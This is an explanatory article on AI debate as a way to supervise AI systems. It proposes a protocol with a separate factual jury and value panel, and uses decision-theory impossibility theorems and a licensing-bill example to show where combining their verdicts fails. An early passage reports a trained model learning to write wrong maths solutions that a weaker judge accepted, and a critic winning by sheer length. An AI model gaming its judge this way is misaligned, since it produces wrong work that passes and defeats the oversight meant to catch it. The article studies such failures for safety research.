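# AI debate with separate judges for facts and values

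## How a debate with a factual jury and a value panel works

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work is too difficult for people to check directly. Two AI systems argue over the answer to a question, and a weaker judge, either a person or a less capable AI model, decides which made the better case. Developers can train the debaters on the judge's decisions, which teaches them to argue in whatever way wins, so the method is useful only if honest argument wins.

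*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the basic game. Each debater states an answer, the two take turns making short statements, and the judge reads the exchange and names a winner. The game is zero-sum, so each debater has a reason to expose the other's weak claims. The proposal depends on the hypothesis that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on vacation. One debater answers Alaska and the other answers Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge does not have to survey every fact about both places, because the debaters narrow the dispute to the point that decides the choice.

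Experiments partly support the hypothesis. Irving and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest and a dishonest debater each committed to a digit and then took turns choosing the pixels, accuracy rose to 88.9%. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues asked people to judge unfamiliar claims about science and technology. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among AI judges, debate helped GPT-5.2, made no significant difference to several other models, and cut the accuracy of one small model, Gemma-3-4B, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

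In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as its judge. Without an opponent, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With a critic arguing against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. However, the researchers had to limit the length of the critiques to stop the critic from winning simply by writing more.

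All of these questions had a correct answer that the researchers knew. Policy questions are harder to fit into this format. One possible debate topic listed in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) is which of two immigration policies is more socially beneficial. To answer, a judge has to predict what each policy would do and decide how much those effects matter, and her verdict does not show which of these judgments decided it. She may have rejected a policy because she doubted it would have the predicted effects, or because she expected those effects and disliked them.

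### The split protocol

In a split protocol, a factual jury judges how likely the relevant states of the world are, and a separate value panel judges how good or bad the outcomes would be. A fixed formula then combines their answers into a verdict. It is doubtful that every question can be divided this way. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), an essay on the human side of debate, describes values as entangled with a large number of facts.

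The factual half of this arrangement has a precedent outside AI. In 1976 a task force advising the US president proposed a "science court", in which scientists on opposite sides of a technical dispute would argue before a panel of judges. In *Science Court Experiment*, Kantrowitz (1977) explained that the court would establish the scientific facts but make no decisions or recommendations about public action. Other people would use its findings to decide what to do. The split protocol also organises that later stage, using a value panel and a formula, and has AI systems argue before both the jury and the panel.

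The protocol runs in five steps.

1. The designer lists the options and the states. An option is something the decision-maker can do. A state is a way the world might turn out that the decision-maker does not control and that affects how good the options are. In the decision theory of the statistician Leonard Savage, which *Language-based Decisions* (2021) summarises, an action is a function from states to outcomes, so an option and a state together fix what happens.

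2. Two AI debaters argue about the states before the factual jury. The jury then gives each state a probability, a number between 0 and 1 for how likely it is, and the probabilities of all the states add up to 1. Jurors do not say which option they prefer.

3. The debaters argue about the outcomes before the value panel. Each panel member takes each state as given and assigns a utility to every option in that state, a number for how good the outcome would be by that member's values. Members who share both a set of utilities and a belief about the facts form a faction. The panel's beliefs about the facts play no part in the verdict, and nobody asks for them.

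4. The formula combines the answers. An option's expected utility is the average of its utilities over the possible states, each weighted by its probability. Here the probabilities come from the jury, and the utility in each state is itself an average over the factions, in which each faction counts according to its faction weight. The faction weights add up to 1. The option with the highest combined score wins.

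5. The debaters receive their reward.

In symbols, if p(s) is the jury's probability for state s, w(f) is the weight of faction f, and u(f, a, s) is that faction's utility for option a in state s, then

score(a) = Σₛ p(s) × Σ_f w(f) × u(f, a, s).

A decision requires both the jury's answer and the panel's. For example, a jury's estimate that strict enforcement is 70% likely doesn't settle whether to pass a law without the panel's value judgments. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) studies the same dependence inside a single model. The evidence may support a probability, but if a utility is missing, the model can't determine the right action. The study trains models to withhold action in such cases.

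Choosing the faction weights is a political decision made outside both debates. A designer might make them equal or proportional to the number of members in each faction. If one faction multiplied all its utilities by ten, it would have ten times its former influence on the score, so the protocol also needs a common scale for utilities, or at least a cap on those a faction may report.

In the simplest form of the reward in step 5, the debater who argued for the winning option wins the debate. Irving and colleagues also consider a graded version, in which one debater receives a score between −1 and 1 and the other receives the negative of that score. Grading discourages a debater who is behind from making a desperate argument that will probably fail, because losing badly gives a lower score than losing narrowly. An option's combined score, rescaled to that range, could serve as the graded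 score.

Another option is to score the debaters separately before the jury and before the panel. Kovařík and Carey analyse a game that would suit the jury. Each debater first states a number, the judge hears the arguments and settles on an estimate, and each debater's score is the opponent's distance from that estimate minus its own. Suppose one debater puts the chance of light enforcement at 0.8, the other at 0.3, and the jury settles on 0.7. The first debater is off by 0.1 and the second by 0.4, so the first scores 0.3 and the second −0.3. In their simplified model, every argument reveals one feature of the world, and the judge updates her beliefs correctly on each. If each debater has N turns, optimal play then leads to the true answer if that answer depends on at most N features. Real jurors will not update so well, and many questions depend on more features than a debate has turns.

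The same reward rule could be applied to the value panel, with utilities in place of probabilities, but there it would reward debaters both for predicting the panel's ratings and for changing them. Events will eventually show whether enforcement was light or strict, which gives an outside check on the jury, but the panel's ratings have no such check.

### The licensing bill

An example shows how the formula can produce a verdict that nobody on the panel wants. A legislature is considering a bill that would require companies in a risky industry to hold a licence. If the bill passes, enforcement will be either light or strict, and nobody knows which. The value panel has two factions. The industry faction would welcome a lightly enforced licence because it would reassure customers at little cost, but would suffer under a strictly enforced one. The safety faction wants strict enforcement and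 thinks a lightly enforced licence is worse than none because it makes dangerous firms look officially approved. Their utilities are as follows.

| | Bill, light enforcement | Bill, strict enforcement | No bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry faction | +1 | −3 | 0 |
| Safety faction | −3 | +1 | 0 |

Each faction also believes it will probably get the enforcement it prefers. The industry faction puts 90% on light enforcement, so it calculates the bill's expected utility as 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−3) = +0.6. The safety faction puts 90% on strict enforcement and gets +0.6 from the same calculation. Having no bill is worth 0 to both, so every member of the panel wants the bill to pass.

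With equal faction weights, the split protocol averages the two factions' utilities. If enforcement is light, the bill scores the average of +1 and −3, which is −1. If enforcement is strict, it scores the average of −3 and +1, which is also −1. The jury's probability therefore makes no difference. Passing no bill scores 0, so the bill fails even though the whole panel supports it.

The rival design is a whole-verdict vote, in which each judge weighs facts and values privately and the protocol combines only their overall preferences. Under that design, the bill would pass unanimously. The split protocol gives a different result because it discards the beliefs on which the factions' support depends. Both factions expect to gain, but in different states, and in each state one faction's loss is three times the other's gain.

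Equal weights are a special case, and the general score is easy to derive. Let q be the jury's probability of light enforcement and w the weight of the industry faction, so that the safety faction has weight 1 − w. The bill's combined utility is w − 3(1 − w) = 4w − 3 under light enforcement, and −3w + (1 − w) = 1 − 4w under strict enforcement. Weighting the first by q and the second by 1 − q gives

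q(4w − 3) + (1 − q)(1 − 4w) = 8(q − ½)(w − ½) − 1.

The bill passes only if this score is above zero, which requires (q − ½)(w − ½) to exceed 1/8. Neither bracket can exceed ½ in absolute value, so both must exceed ¼ in absolute value and have the same sign. The industry faction must therefore hold more than three quarters of the weight while the jury puts more than three quarters on light enforcement, or both numbers must be below one quarter. The bill can still fail when this condition is met. If the jury puts 0.9 on light enforcement, for example, the industry faction needs a weight above about 0.81. With both numbers at 0.9, the score is only +0.28. With the jury's number at 0.9 and the industry faction's weight at 0.1, it is −2.28.

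So the bill passes when one faction dominates the panel and the jury largely shares that faction's forecast. The other faction's agreement does not help it pass. Theorems from economics and philosophy show that such conflicts are general and do not depend on the numbers chosen here.

Under the formula, a small rise in q changes the score by 8(w − ½) times that amount, which is zero when the weights are equal. Debaters rewarded only for the combined score would then gain nothing from arguing well before the jury, and the jury would learn little from them. A separate reward for the factual debate would preserve their incentive to argue well and leave the jury with a useful estimate if someone later changed the weights.

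### Experiments so far

No published debate experiment appears to have used both a factual jury and a value panel. Several resemble one half of the design.

There is better evidence for the jury than for the value panel. Carro and colleagues write that earlier debate experiments used a single judge for each question, and they tested groups of judges on factual claims. When people read a debate and then voted independently, the group's accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. When votes were weighted by each judge's stated confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion among the judges after the debate did not improve accuracy (63.0% before discussion and 62.2% after). With AI judges, discussion could do harm when all of them were copies of one model. In seven-member panels of copies, judges in a correct minority abandoned their answer 16.5% of the time, while judges in a mistaken minority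 switched to the correct answer only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. These results favour a jury of varied members who answer separately, at least for questions with two possible answers. The judges chose between two statements and reported their confidence, which is simpler than giving probabilities to several states.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) is another test of the factual side. Human judges questioned two AI debaters over three rounds, then rated a claim as true or false and justified their rating in writing. They did not make a separate judgment about values.

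There is less work on values. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the original paper, called for tests on value-laden questions where the judges' biases play a role. Eight years later, Kenton and colleagues named subjective value judgments as a task for which debate is needed, but they had tested it only on mathematics. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) used subjective questions and assigned its AI judges personas that tended to disagree with the position the debater believed. But it focused on the debaters' beliefs and did not try to combine the values of different judges.

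Two other systems come closer to separating facts from values. *KITA AI* (2026) stages a debate on a public policy among AI agents that represent different stakeholders, and reports the potential outcomes of each position under several value systems, which is close to what a value panel would supply. In *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026), a single AI adjudicator scores each side on logic and ethics and takes a weighted average, so a high ethics score can make up for poor logic. The split protocol uses separate judges and calculates expected utility, which multiplies the probability of each outcome by its value. An outcome that the jury considers impossible therefore adds nothing to an option's score, however good it would be.

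The mathematical theory of debate does not yet cover this design either. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) prove that under their protocol honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, provided that the question can be broken into smaller claims without making the answer too sensitive to an error in any one of them. They model human judgment as a single source of yes-or-no answers, as they say all earlier theoretical work on debate has done. That model suits many of the claims a factual jury would hear, such as whether a regulator has enough inspectors to enforce a law strictly, but it cannot represent several factions that give different and equally sincere answers to the same question.

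## The theorems against combining beliefs and values separately

Economists and statisticians, unlike debate theorists, have long studied groups whose members each bring their own beliefs and values to a decision. In a 1968 textbook, the statistician Howard Raiffa pointed out that every expert on a panel may prefer one option to another, yet the other may have the higher expected utility when it is calculated from the experts' average probabilities and average utilities (recounted in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004). Later researchers asked whether some method other than averaging would avoid this problem.

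### Hylland and Zeckhauser's theorem

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, showed that no reasonable method can combine a group's beliefs and values separately. They started from the standard Bayesian account, in which an individual forms probabilities and utilities independently of each other and then maximises expected utility. They imposed four conditions on extending this account to a group.

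1. The group's probabilities depend only on the members' probabilities. If members change what they want but not what they expect, the group's forecast stays where it was.

2. The group's utilities depend only on the members' utilities. A member who becomes more pessimistic about the facts does not thereby change how good the group considers an outcome to be.

3. If all members hold the same probabilities, the group adopts them.

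4. The ex ante Pareto principle holds. If every member, judging by his or her own beliefs and values, prefers one option to another, the group prefers it too.

The first two conditions describe the separation that a split protocol is meant to achieve. The third is a very weak requirement that excludes, for example, a rule giving every state equal probability regardless of what the members think. The fourth seems to be the minimum that a group owes its members.

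Hylland and Zeckhauser proved that only a dictatorial rule for beliefs meets all four conditions. Under a dictatorial rule, the group always adopts the same member's probabilities. The theorem therefore excludes averaging the forecasts, taking their median, multiplying them together, and giving better forecasters more weight, unless one forecaster gets all the weight.

The theorem concerns rules that must work for every combination of beliefs and values the members might hold. A rule that fails for some combinations may still work in a group whose members mostly agree.

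### The conflict as a bet

A bet between two people shows the core of the argument. Suppose person 1 puts the chance of rain tomorrow at p₁ and person 2 puts it at a lower value, p₂. Let r be any number between the two. The group scores each outcome by a weighted sum of the two people's utilities, with positive weights w₁ and w₂ that add up to 1. Someone offers them the following bet, with stakes measured in utility.

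| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | gains (1 − r)/w₁ | loses r/w₁ |
| Person 2 | loses (1 − r)/w₂ | gains r/w₂ |
| Weighted sum for the group | 0 | 0 |

Person 1 calculates an expected gain of

p₁(1 − r)/w₁ − (1 − p₁)r/w₁ = (p₁ − r)/w₁,

which is positive because p₁ is above r. Person 2 calculates

−p₂(1 − r)/w₂ + (1 − p₂)r/w₂ = (r − p₂)/w₂,

which is positive because p₂ is below r. Both people want the bet. But multiplying each person's stake by that person's weight gives (1 − r) − (1 − r) = 0 if it rains and −r + r = 0 if it doesn't, so the group is indifferent.

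If each of them must also pay a small fee in either state, and the fee is lower than either person's expected gain, both still want the bet. But the group's score is now minus the fee in both states, so the group rejects the bet, which violates the ex ante Pareto principle.

For example, suppose person 1 has a weight of 0.8 and thinks rain is 60% likely, person 2 has a weight of 0.2 and thinks it is 20% likely, and r is 0.4. If it rains, person 1 gains 0.75 and person 2 loses 3. If it stays dry, person 1 loses 0.5 and person 2 gains 2. Person 1 expects to gain 0.25 and person 2 expects to gain 1. After each pays a fee of 0.1, they still expect to gain 0.15 and 0.9, but the group's score is −0.1 whether or not it rains. The licensing bill is a bet of the same form, with equal weights, stakes of 2 and a fee of 1.

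The group's score for the bet is negative whether or not it rains, so the group would reject the bet at any probability of rain, and pooling its members' forecasts differently couldn't change that. Changing the weights doesn't help either, since new stakes can be chosen that recreate the problem under the new weights.

The argument so far assumes that the group scores outcomes by a weighted sum of its members' utilities. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that, when everyone accepts the same probabilities, a group must do this if it maximises expected utility and respects unanimity. His theorem still allows one person to have all the weight.

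Suppose person 1's values get all the weight, so w₂ is zero. The bet above no longer works, because its stakes require dividing by w₂. But the group can still violate the Pareto principle if its probability differs from person 1's. Suppose person 1 puts the probability of rain at 0.6 and the group puts it at 0.5. An option gives person 1 a gain of 0.45 if it rains and a loss of 0.55 if it doesn't, and gives person 2 a tiny gain either way. Person 1 expects to gain 0.05, and person 2 is certain to gain. The group counts only person 1's utilities but uses its own probability, so it expects to lose 0.05 and refuses. If the group's probability is higher than person 1's, the reverse bet works. The group can therefore avoid violating the principle only by taking both its values and its beliefs from the same person.

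### What the bet assumes about diversity

The bet's stakes must raise one person's utility while lowering the other's by a chosen amount, which is possible only if each person's utility can vary independently of the other's. If the two people had identical values, anything that helped one would help the other equally, so no such bet would be possible.

In *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, Mongin gives this assumption an exact form, called affine independence: no member's utility function can be built by multiplying the others' by constants, adding the results together and adding a fixed number. He shows that this is equivalent to there being, for every member, a pair of lotteries between which only that member has a preference. For two people the condition is mild. It fails only if their utilities are identical or exactly opposed, apart from the choice of scale, or if one of them is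 indifferent between all outcomes. When the condition holds, there is a mixture of outcomes from which small changes in either person's utility are possible in any direction. Stakes that are too large for the available outcomes can be scaled down without changing the signs of the expected gains.

The condition is harder to meet with more people, because n utility functions can be affinely independent only if there are at least n + 1 different outcomes. Ten factions judging three outcomes cannot meet it, however sharply they disagree. The theorem then no longer guarantees a conflict, but particular conflicts can still occur. The bill in the licensing example would still fail if eight more factions with similar views joined the panel.

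The theorems also allow any conceivable option. In Savage's theory, every way of assigning outcomes to states counts as an option, including a bet that nobody would ever offer. A legislature choosing among three bills may never face a case in which the formula contradicts its members' unanimous preference. The theorems prove that such cases exist for any non-dictatorial formula, given enough diversity, but not how often they arise among the options real groups face.

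### From two people to many

Mongin's proof for larger groups uses a short piece of algebra in place of the bet. Let p₀ and u₀ be the group's probability and utility, and let pᵢ, uᵢ and wᵢ be the probability, utility and weight of member i. Choose some outcome as a baseline and set everyone's utility for it to zero. If the group maximises expected utility and respects unanimity, its expected utility for any option must be a weighted sum of the members' own expected utilities. Apply this to an option that yields outcome x in state s and the baseline in every other state:

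p₀(s)u₀(x) = Σᵢ wᵢpᵢ(s)uᵢ(x).

Apply it also to an option that yields x in every state, where the probabilities drop out:

u₀(x) = Σᵢ wᵢuᵢ(x).

Multiplying the second equation by p₀(s) and subtracting the first leaves

Σᵢ wᵢ[p₀(s) − pᵢ(s)]uᵢ(x) = 0.

This has to hold for every outcome x. If the utilities are affinely independent, they cannot cancel one another across all outcomes, so each coefficient must be zero. Each member therefore either has zero weight or has the same probabilities as the group. The group can give weight to several members only if they already agree about the facts.

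Statisticians had proved the case of two people a few years earlier. Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish (1989), in *On the Shared Preferences of Two Bayesian Decision Makers*, considered two people who differ in both their probabilities and their utilities, and looked for a third set of preferences that also follows expected utility and respects every preference they share. The only preferences that qualify are those of one person or the other, so no compromise with beliefs and values in between is possible.

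Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, extended the analysis to any number of people within Savage's theory, where probabilities and utilities are both inferred from a person's choices. He showed that the result depends on which Pareto condition the group must satisfy. Weak Pareto requires the group to prefer an option when every member strictly prefers it. Under weak Pareto and the independence assumptions, only dictatorial solutions remain. Strong Pareto adds that the group must also prefer an option when at least one member strictly prefers it and the rest are indifferent. Under strong Pareto there is no solution, because even dictatorship fails. When the dictator is indifferent between two options, a group that copies the dictator is indifferent too, even if another member strictly prefers one and nobody prefers the other.

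In *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, Mongin shows that if the members' utilities are independent, the group must take its probabilities from one member. If their probabilities are independent, meaning that no member's can be written as a weighted combination of the others', the group must take its utilities from one member. If both are independent, the same member must supply the group's probabilities and utilities. Probabilities can be independent only if there are at least as many states as people, so those of three or more factions cannot be independent when the only question is whether enforcement will be light or strict.

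The three theorems differ mainly in what they assume about the group's procedure.

| | Hylland and Zeckhauser | Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish | Mongin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group | Any number of people | Two people | Any number of people |
| What has to exist | A rule for every combination of beliefs and values | Group preferences for one given pair of people | Group preferences for one given set of people |
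| Beliefs and values combined separately? | Assumed | Not assumed | Not assumed |
| Diversity | The rule must handle all cases | The two differ in beliefs and in values | Beliefs, utilities or both are independent |
| Result | A dictator for beliefs | The group copies one of the two people | A dictator under weak Pareto, no solution under strong Pareto |

The third row matters for anyone hoping to repair the split protocol. Hylland and Zeckhauser assumed separation, which suggests that a designer could avoid their result by letting the group's beliefs depend partly on its members' values, or the reverse. The later theorems rule this out, because they assume only that the group arrives at one probability for each state and one utility for each outcome, by any procedure, and that it respects unanimity.

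### When the conflict disappears

Weighted averages work if the members share either their beliefs or their values. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich 2021) describes averaging both beliefs and values as the classic approach, and expanding the formula for that approach shows where it fails.

Let the group average the two people's probabilities with weights c₁ and c₂, which add up to 1, and their utilities with weights w₁ and w₂ as before. Write E₁(u₂) for person 2's expected utility calculated with person 1's probabilities, and so on. The group's score for an option is then

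c₁w₁E₁(u₁) + c₂w₂E₂(u₂) + c₁w₂E₁(u₂) + c₂w₁E₂(u₁).

The first two terms contain each person's expected utility under their own beliefs, which is what the Pareto principle concerns. Each of the last two evaluates one person's interests using the other person's beliefs. In the rain bet before the fee, each person's side of the bet has negative expected utility under the other's forecast, and these negative terms exactly cancel the positive ones.

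If the two people have the same beliefs, E₁ and E₂ are equal, and the score reduces to w₁E(u₁) + w₂E(u₂). An option that both prefer raises both terms, so the group prefers it. If they have the same utilities instead, the score reduces to c₁E₁(u) + c₂E₂(u), and the same reasoning applies. Two people who both want the bridge to stand but disagree about which design is stronger can average their forecasts without overriding a unanimous choice.

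A larger group can also escape the conflict without fully agreeing on either beliefs or values. Mongin notes that non-dictatorial solutions may exist when the independence assumptions fail, and the formula above suggests a simple case in which two people join the original pair. Person 3 has person 1's beliefs and person 2's values, and person 4 has person 2's beliefs and person 1's values. Each term in the formula is now one member's expected utility. If the group averages the two beliefs equally and the two sets of values equally, its score for an option is the average of the four members' expected utilities, so it will never reject an option that all of them prefer.

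The new members prevent the conflict by voting against the bet. Person 3, for example, agrees that rain is likely but would lose if it rained. In the licensing example, the new members would be a safety advocate who expects light enforcement and an industry supporter who expects strict enforcement, and both would oppose the bill. The conflict is therefore most likely on panels where beliefs and values go together, so that everyone who wants a certain kind of enforcement also expects it.

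### What a group gives up by respecting unanimity

Like these theorems, Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem ends in a dictator. Arrow showed that only a dictatorial method can turn every possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent group ranking while respecting unanimity and comparing any two options only by how people rank those two. But differences of belief play no part in his result. As Mongin and Pivato (2018) point out in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, Arrow's options have no internal structure, and the natural reading is that everyone is certain what they are and agrees on their description. Arrow's framework also leaves out how strongly people prefer one option to another, and adding comparable utilities is a standard way around his theorem. The rain bet already uses comparable utilities, yet the conflict arises even over a single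 choice between two options.

A group can always respect unanimity if it stops behaving like a single rational individual. The simplest method is a version of the whole-verdict vote in which each person reports an expected utility and the group takes the weighted sum. An option that everyone prefers then always wins. In the rain bet before the fee, the sum is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.4, and the group accepts.

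However, such a group has no stable view of the facts. Savage's axiom P4 requires that a person's preference for betting on one event over another not depend on the prize. Chambers and Hayashi (2006), in *Preference aggregation under uncertainty*, argue that strong Pareto is incompatible with this axiom alone, and also with P3 alone, which requires the ranking of outcomes to be the same in every state. The rain example shows why P4 fails. Suppose only person 1 wants the prize. Person 1 thinks rain is more likely than not and would rather bet on it, and person 2 doesn't care, so strong Pareto requires the group to bet on rain. Now suppose the prize is something only person 2 wants. Person 2 thinks rain is unlikely, so the group has to bet on dry weather. Anyone inferring the group's forecast from its choices would get a different answer for each prize.

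Mongin examined whether it would help to let the value of an outcome depend on the state in which it occurs. The weighted total of the members' expected utilities then satisfies every version of the Pareto principle, whatever their beliefs and values. But the group's choices no longer reveal its probabilities, because doubling the probability of rain relative to dry weather while halving all utilities in the rain state leaves every choice unchanged. One way to recover the probabilities is to ask people what they would prefer if they held some stated belief other than their own. When Mongin required the group to respect unanimity in these hypothetical preferences as well as in actual ones, a dictator for beliefs reappeared, at least across states where the members' utilities were diverse enough.

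A split protocol could imitate the whole-verdict total by letting the faction weights change with the facts. If q(s) is the group's probability for state s, then

Σᵢ wᵢ Σₛ pᵢ(s)uᵢ(a, s) = Σₛ q(s) Σᵢ [wᵢpᵢ(s)/q(s)]uᵢ(a, s).

The term in square brackets acts as member i's weight in state s, and it is larger in states that the member considers likely. With q(rain) at 0.4, person 1's weight rises from 0.8 to 1.2 if it rains and falls to about 0.53 if it doesn't, while person 2's falls from 0.2 to 0.1 if it rains and rises to about 0.27 if it doesn't. These weights restore the unanimous verdict, but they break Hylland and Zeckhauser's second condition, because the group's values now depend on what its members believe. A factual jury that supplied q would also have no influence on the decision, because q multiplies each state's score and divides each weight, so it cancels.

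## What the theorems forbid and permit when the judges are different people

The theorems concern people who each hold both beliefs and values. A split protocol takes beliefs from one body and values from another, so it is not obvious that the theorems apply. No published work appears to settle whether they do. The three cases below are newly derived from the published theorems, and the answer depends on who sits on the two bodies and whose forecast the panel members use.

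### The same people on both bodies

If the members of the value panel also serve as the factual jury, each reports a probability in one debate and utilities in the other. Hylland and Zeckhauser's theorem then applies directly. The theorem's first two conditions are rules of the protocol, and almost any sensible jury procedure meets the third, that the group adopts a probability all its members share. The protocol will therefore reject some options that every member prefers, unless it always takes its probabilities from the same person.

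In the licensing example, a jury split equally between the two factions would average their forecasts of 90% and 10% to get 50%, and the bill would score −1. Using only the industry faction's forecast would change nothing as long as the faction weights are equal. If the protocol also used only that faction's utilities, the bill would score +0.6, but the safety faction would have no say.

Choosing different people for the jury and the panel does not avoid the problem if both come from the same population. A large random jury would contain about the same mix of forecasts as the panel, and its average forecast would again be close to 50%.

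### A separate panel with private beliefs

Now suppose the jurors come from outside the panel, perhaps former inspectors who know how regulators behave. The panel members still have their own opinions about enforcement, but nobody asks for them. The verdict can then go against the panel's view even when its members agree about everything.

Take a panel made up entirely of the industry faction. Every member puts 90% on light enforcement and expects the bill to be worth +0.6. The jury finds that light enforcement is only 20% likely, so the protocol calculates

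0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−3) = −2.2

and the bill fails. This is not a case of spurious unanimity, because the members share both their beliefs and their values. They simply disagree with the jury about the facts.

Mongin's algebra implies that a separate jury makes the conflict harder to escape. If the members' utilities are independent, a group that respects unanimity must have the same probabilities as every member whose utilities carry weight. When the members supply the probabilities, the group can always meet this condition by adopting one member's probabilities and giving weight only to that member's utilities. An outside jury's probabilities would match a panel member's only by coincidence. Even a panel of one person would be overruled on some conceivable option whenever her probabilities differed from the jury's.

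Such a protocol also fails the weaker condition that Gilboa and colleagues proposed, which protects unanimity only where everyone agrees on the relevant probabilities. They prove that a group meets this condition only if its probabilities are a weighted combination of its members' probabilities, with weights that add up to 1. If every panel member says 90%, no such combination gives 20%.

Small disagreements with the jury often leave the verdict unchanged. The industry faction's utilities for the bill differ by 4 between light and strict enforcement, so each percentage point the jury takes off the chance of light enforcement lowers the bill's score by 0.04. The score stays positive until the jury's figure falls to 75%. In general, with two states, replacing a member's forecast with the jury's changes her expected gain by the gap between the forecasts multiplied by the difference between her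 gains in the two states. If this change is smaller than the expected gain for every member, the verdict follows the panel. The verdict is most likely to depart from the panel when the decision is close or when an option's value depends heavily on the disputed fact.

The protocol ignores the jurors' own values. Suppose the jurors who give light enforcement a 20% chance share the safety faction's utilities. The bill is worth 0.2 × (−3) + 0.8 × 1 = +0.2 to each of them. Every juror and every panel member wants the bill to pass, but its score is still −2.2. The formula combines the jurors' expectation of strict enforcement with the panel's dislike of it, although no individual holds both.

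Private beliefs also give panel members a reason to misreport their utilities. If the industry faction knows that the jury has settled on 20%, it can keep the bill from failing by rating strict enforcement at −0.2 instead of −3, which raises the score to +0.04. Collecting the ratings before the jury reports would make this harder, although members could still guess what the jury will find.

### A panel that accepts the jury's finding

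In the third case, panel members supply only utilities and judge the options by the jury's probability, so everyone uses the same forecast. Harsanyi's 1955 theorem, from *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, covers this situation. It concerns lotteries, which are options whose outcomes have known probabilities that everyone accepts. The theorem has three conditions.

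1. Each member's preferences between lotteries follow expected utility theory. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, list four axioms behind the theory. A person can compare any two lotteries, and her comparisons are transitive. Mixing the same chance of a third lottery into two others does not change which she prefers. If she ranks one lottery above a second and the second above a third, then some mixture of the first and third is better than the second, and some other mixture is worse.

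2. The group's preferences follow expected utility theory as well.

3. The group respects unanimity. If every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. If at least one member prefers the first and nobody prefers the second, the group prefers the first.

Under these conditions, the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, apart from an added constant:

W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + b.

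Pivato, in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, shows what each version of the third condition implies about the weights. If the group only has to be indifferent whenever every member is, some weights could be negative, and the group would count those members' gains as losses. If it must also rank one lottery at least as high as another whenever every member does, no weight is negative. The full condition makes every weight positive. If for each member there are two lotteries that only that member has a preference between, the weights are unique, except that they can all be multiplied by the same number.

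Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use a fruit example to explain why the utilities have to be added. Ann wants an apple, Bob wants a strawberry, and both like coconuts least. In one lottery, both get their preferred fruit if a fair coin lands heads and a coconut if it lands tails. In another, Ann gets the apple on heads, Bob gets the strawberry on tails, and the other person gets a coconut. Each person has an even chance of their preferred fruit in both lotteries, so both are indifferent between them, and the group must be too.

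If we set the group's utility for two coconuts at zero, the first lottery is worth half the group's utility for satisfying both people. The second is worth half its utility for satisfying Ann alone plus half its utility for satisfying Bob alone. The utility of satisfying both must therefore equal the sum of the other two. When only Ann's fruit varies, the group has to rank the lotteries as she does, so its utility is hers multiplied by a weight, and the same holds for Bob.

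This argument would fail if Bob thought the coin favoured heads. He would then prefer the first lottery, in which he gets the strawberry on heads, and the group would no longer have to be indifferent. The argument works only if everyone accepts the same probability, which the jury can supply in a split protocol.

The protocol's formula is a weighted sum of utilities, so it never rejects an option that all panel members prefer when they use the jury's probability. In the licensing example, the panel members are no longer unanimous once they all accept the same probability, whatever its value.

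| Jury's probability of light enforcement | Bill's value to industry faction | Bill's value to safety faction | Score at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +0.6 | −2.6 | −1 |
| 50% | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 20% | −2.2 | +0.2 | −1 |

The industry faction supports the bill only if the jury's figure is above 75%, and the safety faction supports it only if the figure is below 25%. So at least one faction opposes the bill whatever the jury finds.

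Harsanyi's theorem also rules out some formulas that a designer might prefer to a weighted sum. Suppose the designer wants to protect whichever faction does worse, and so scores each state by the lower of the two factions' utilities. An option gives one faction +4 and the other −1 in the first state, and the reverse in the second. Everyone agrees that the two states are equally likely, so each faction expects to gain 1.5. But the lower utility is −1 in both states, so the formula rejects the option even though both factions favor it and agree about the facts.

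Some critics reject the requirement that the group follow expected utility theory. Mongin and Pivato discuss an example from the economist Peter Diamond, in which one policy always benefits the same person and another lets a fair coin decide which of two people benefits. An equally weighted sum of the two people's utilities ranks the policies equally, but Diamond thought the second was better because it gave both people a fair chance.

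The theorem does not determine the faction weights either, because their size depends on the scale used for each faction's utilities. Lotteries can fix the utilities within one faction. An industry member might say that no bill is as good as a 75% chance of a lightly enforced licence and a 25% chance of a strictly enforced one. Utilities of 0 for no bill, +1 for light enforcement and −3 for strict enforcement fit that answer, since 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−3) = 0. The question states the chances, so her own forecast of enforcement does not affect the answer. But her attitude to risk does, and the economist Amartya Sen objected that such numbers need not measure how strongly people prefer one outcome to another. Mongin and Pivato reply that further assumptions can give the numbers this meaning, and that each set of assumptions must be judged on its merits.

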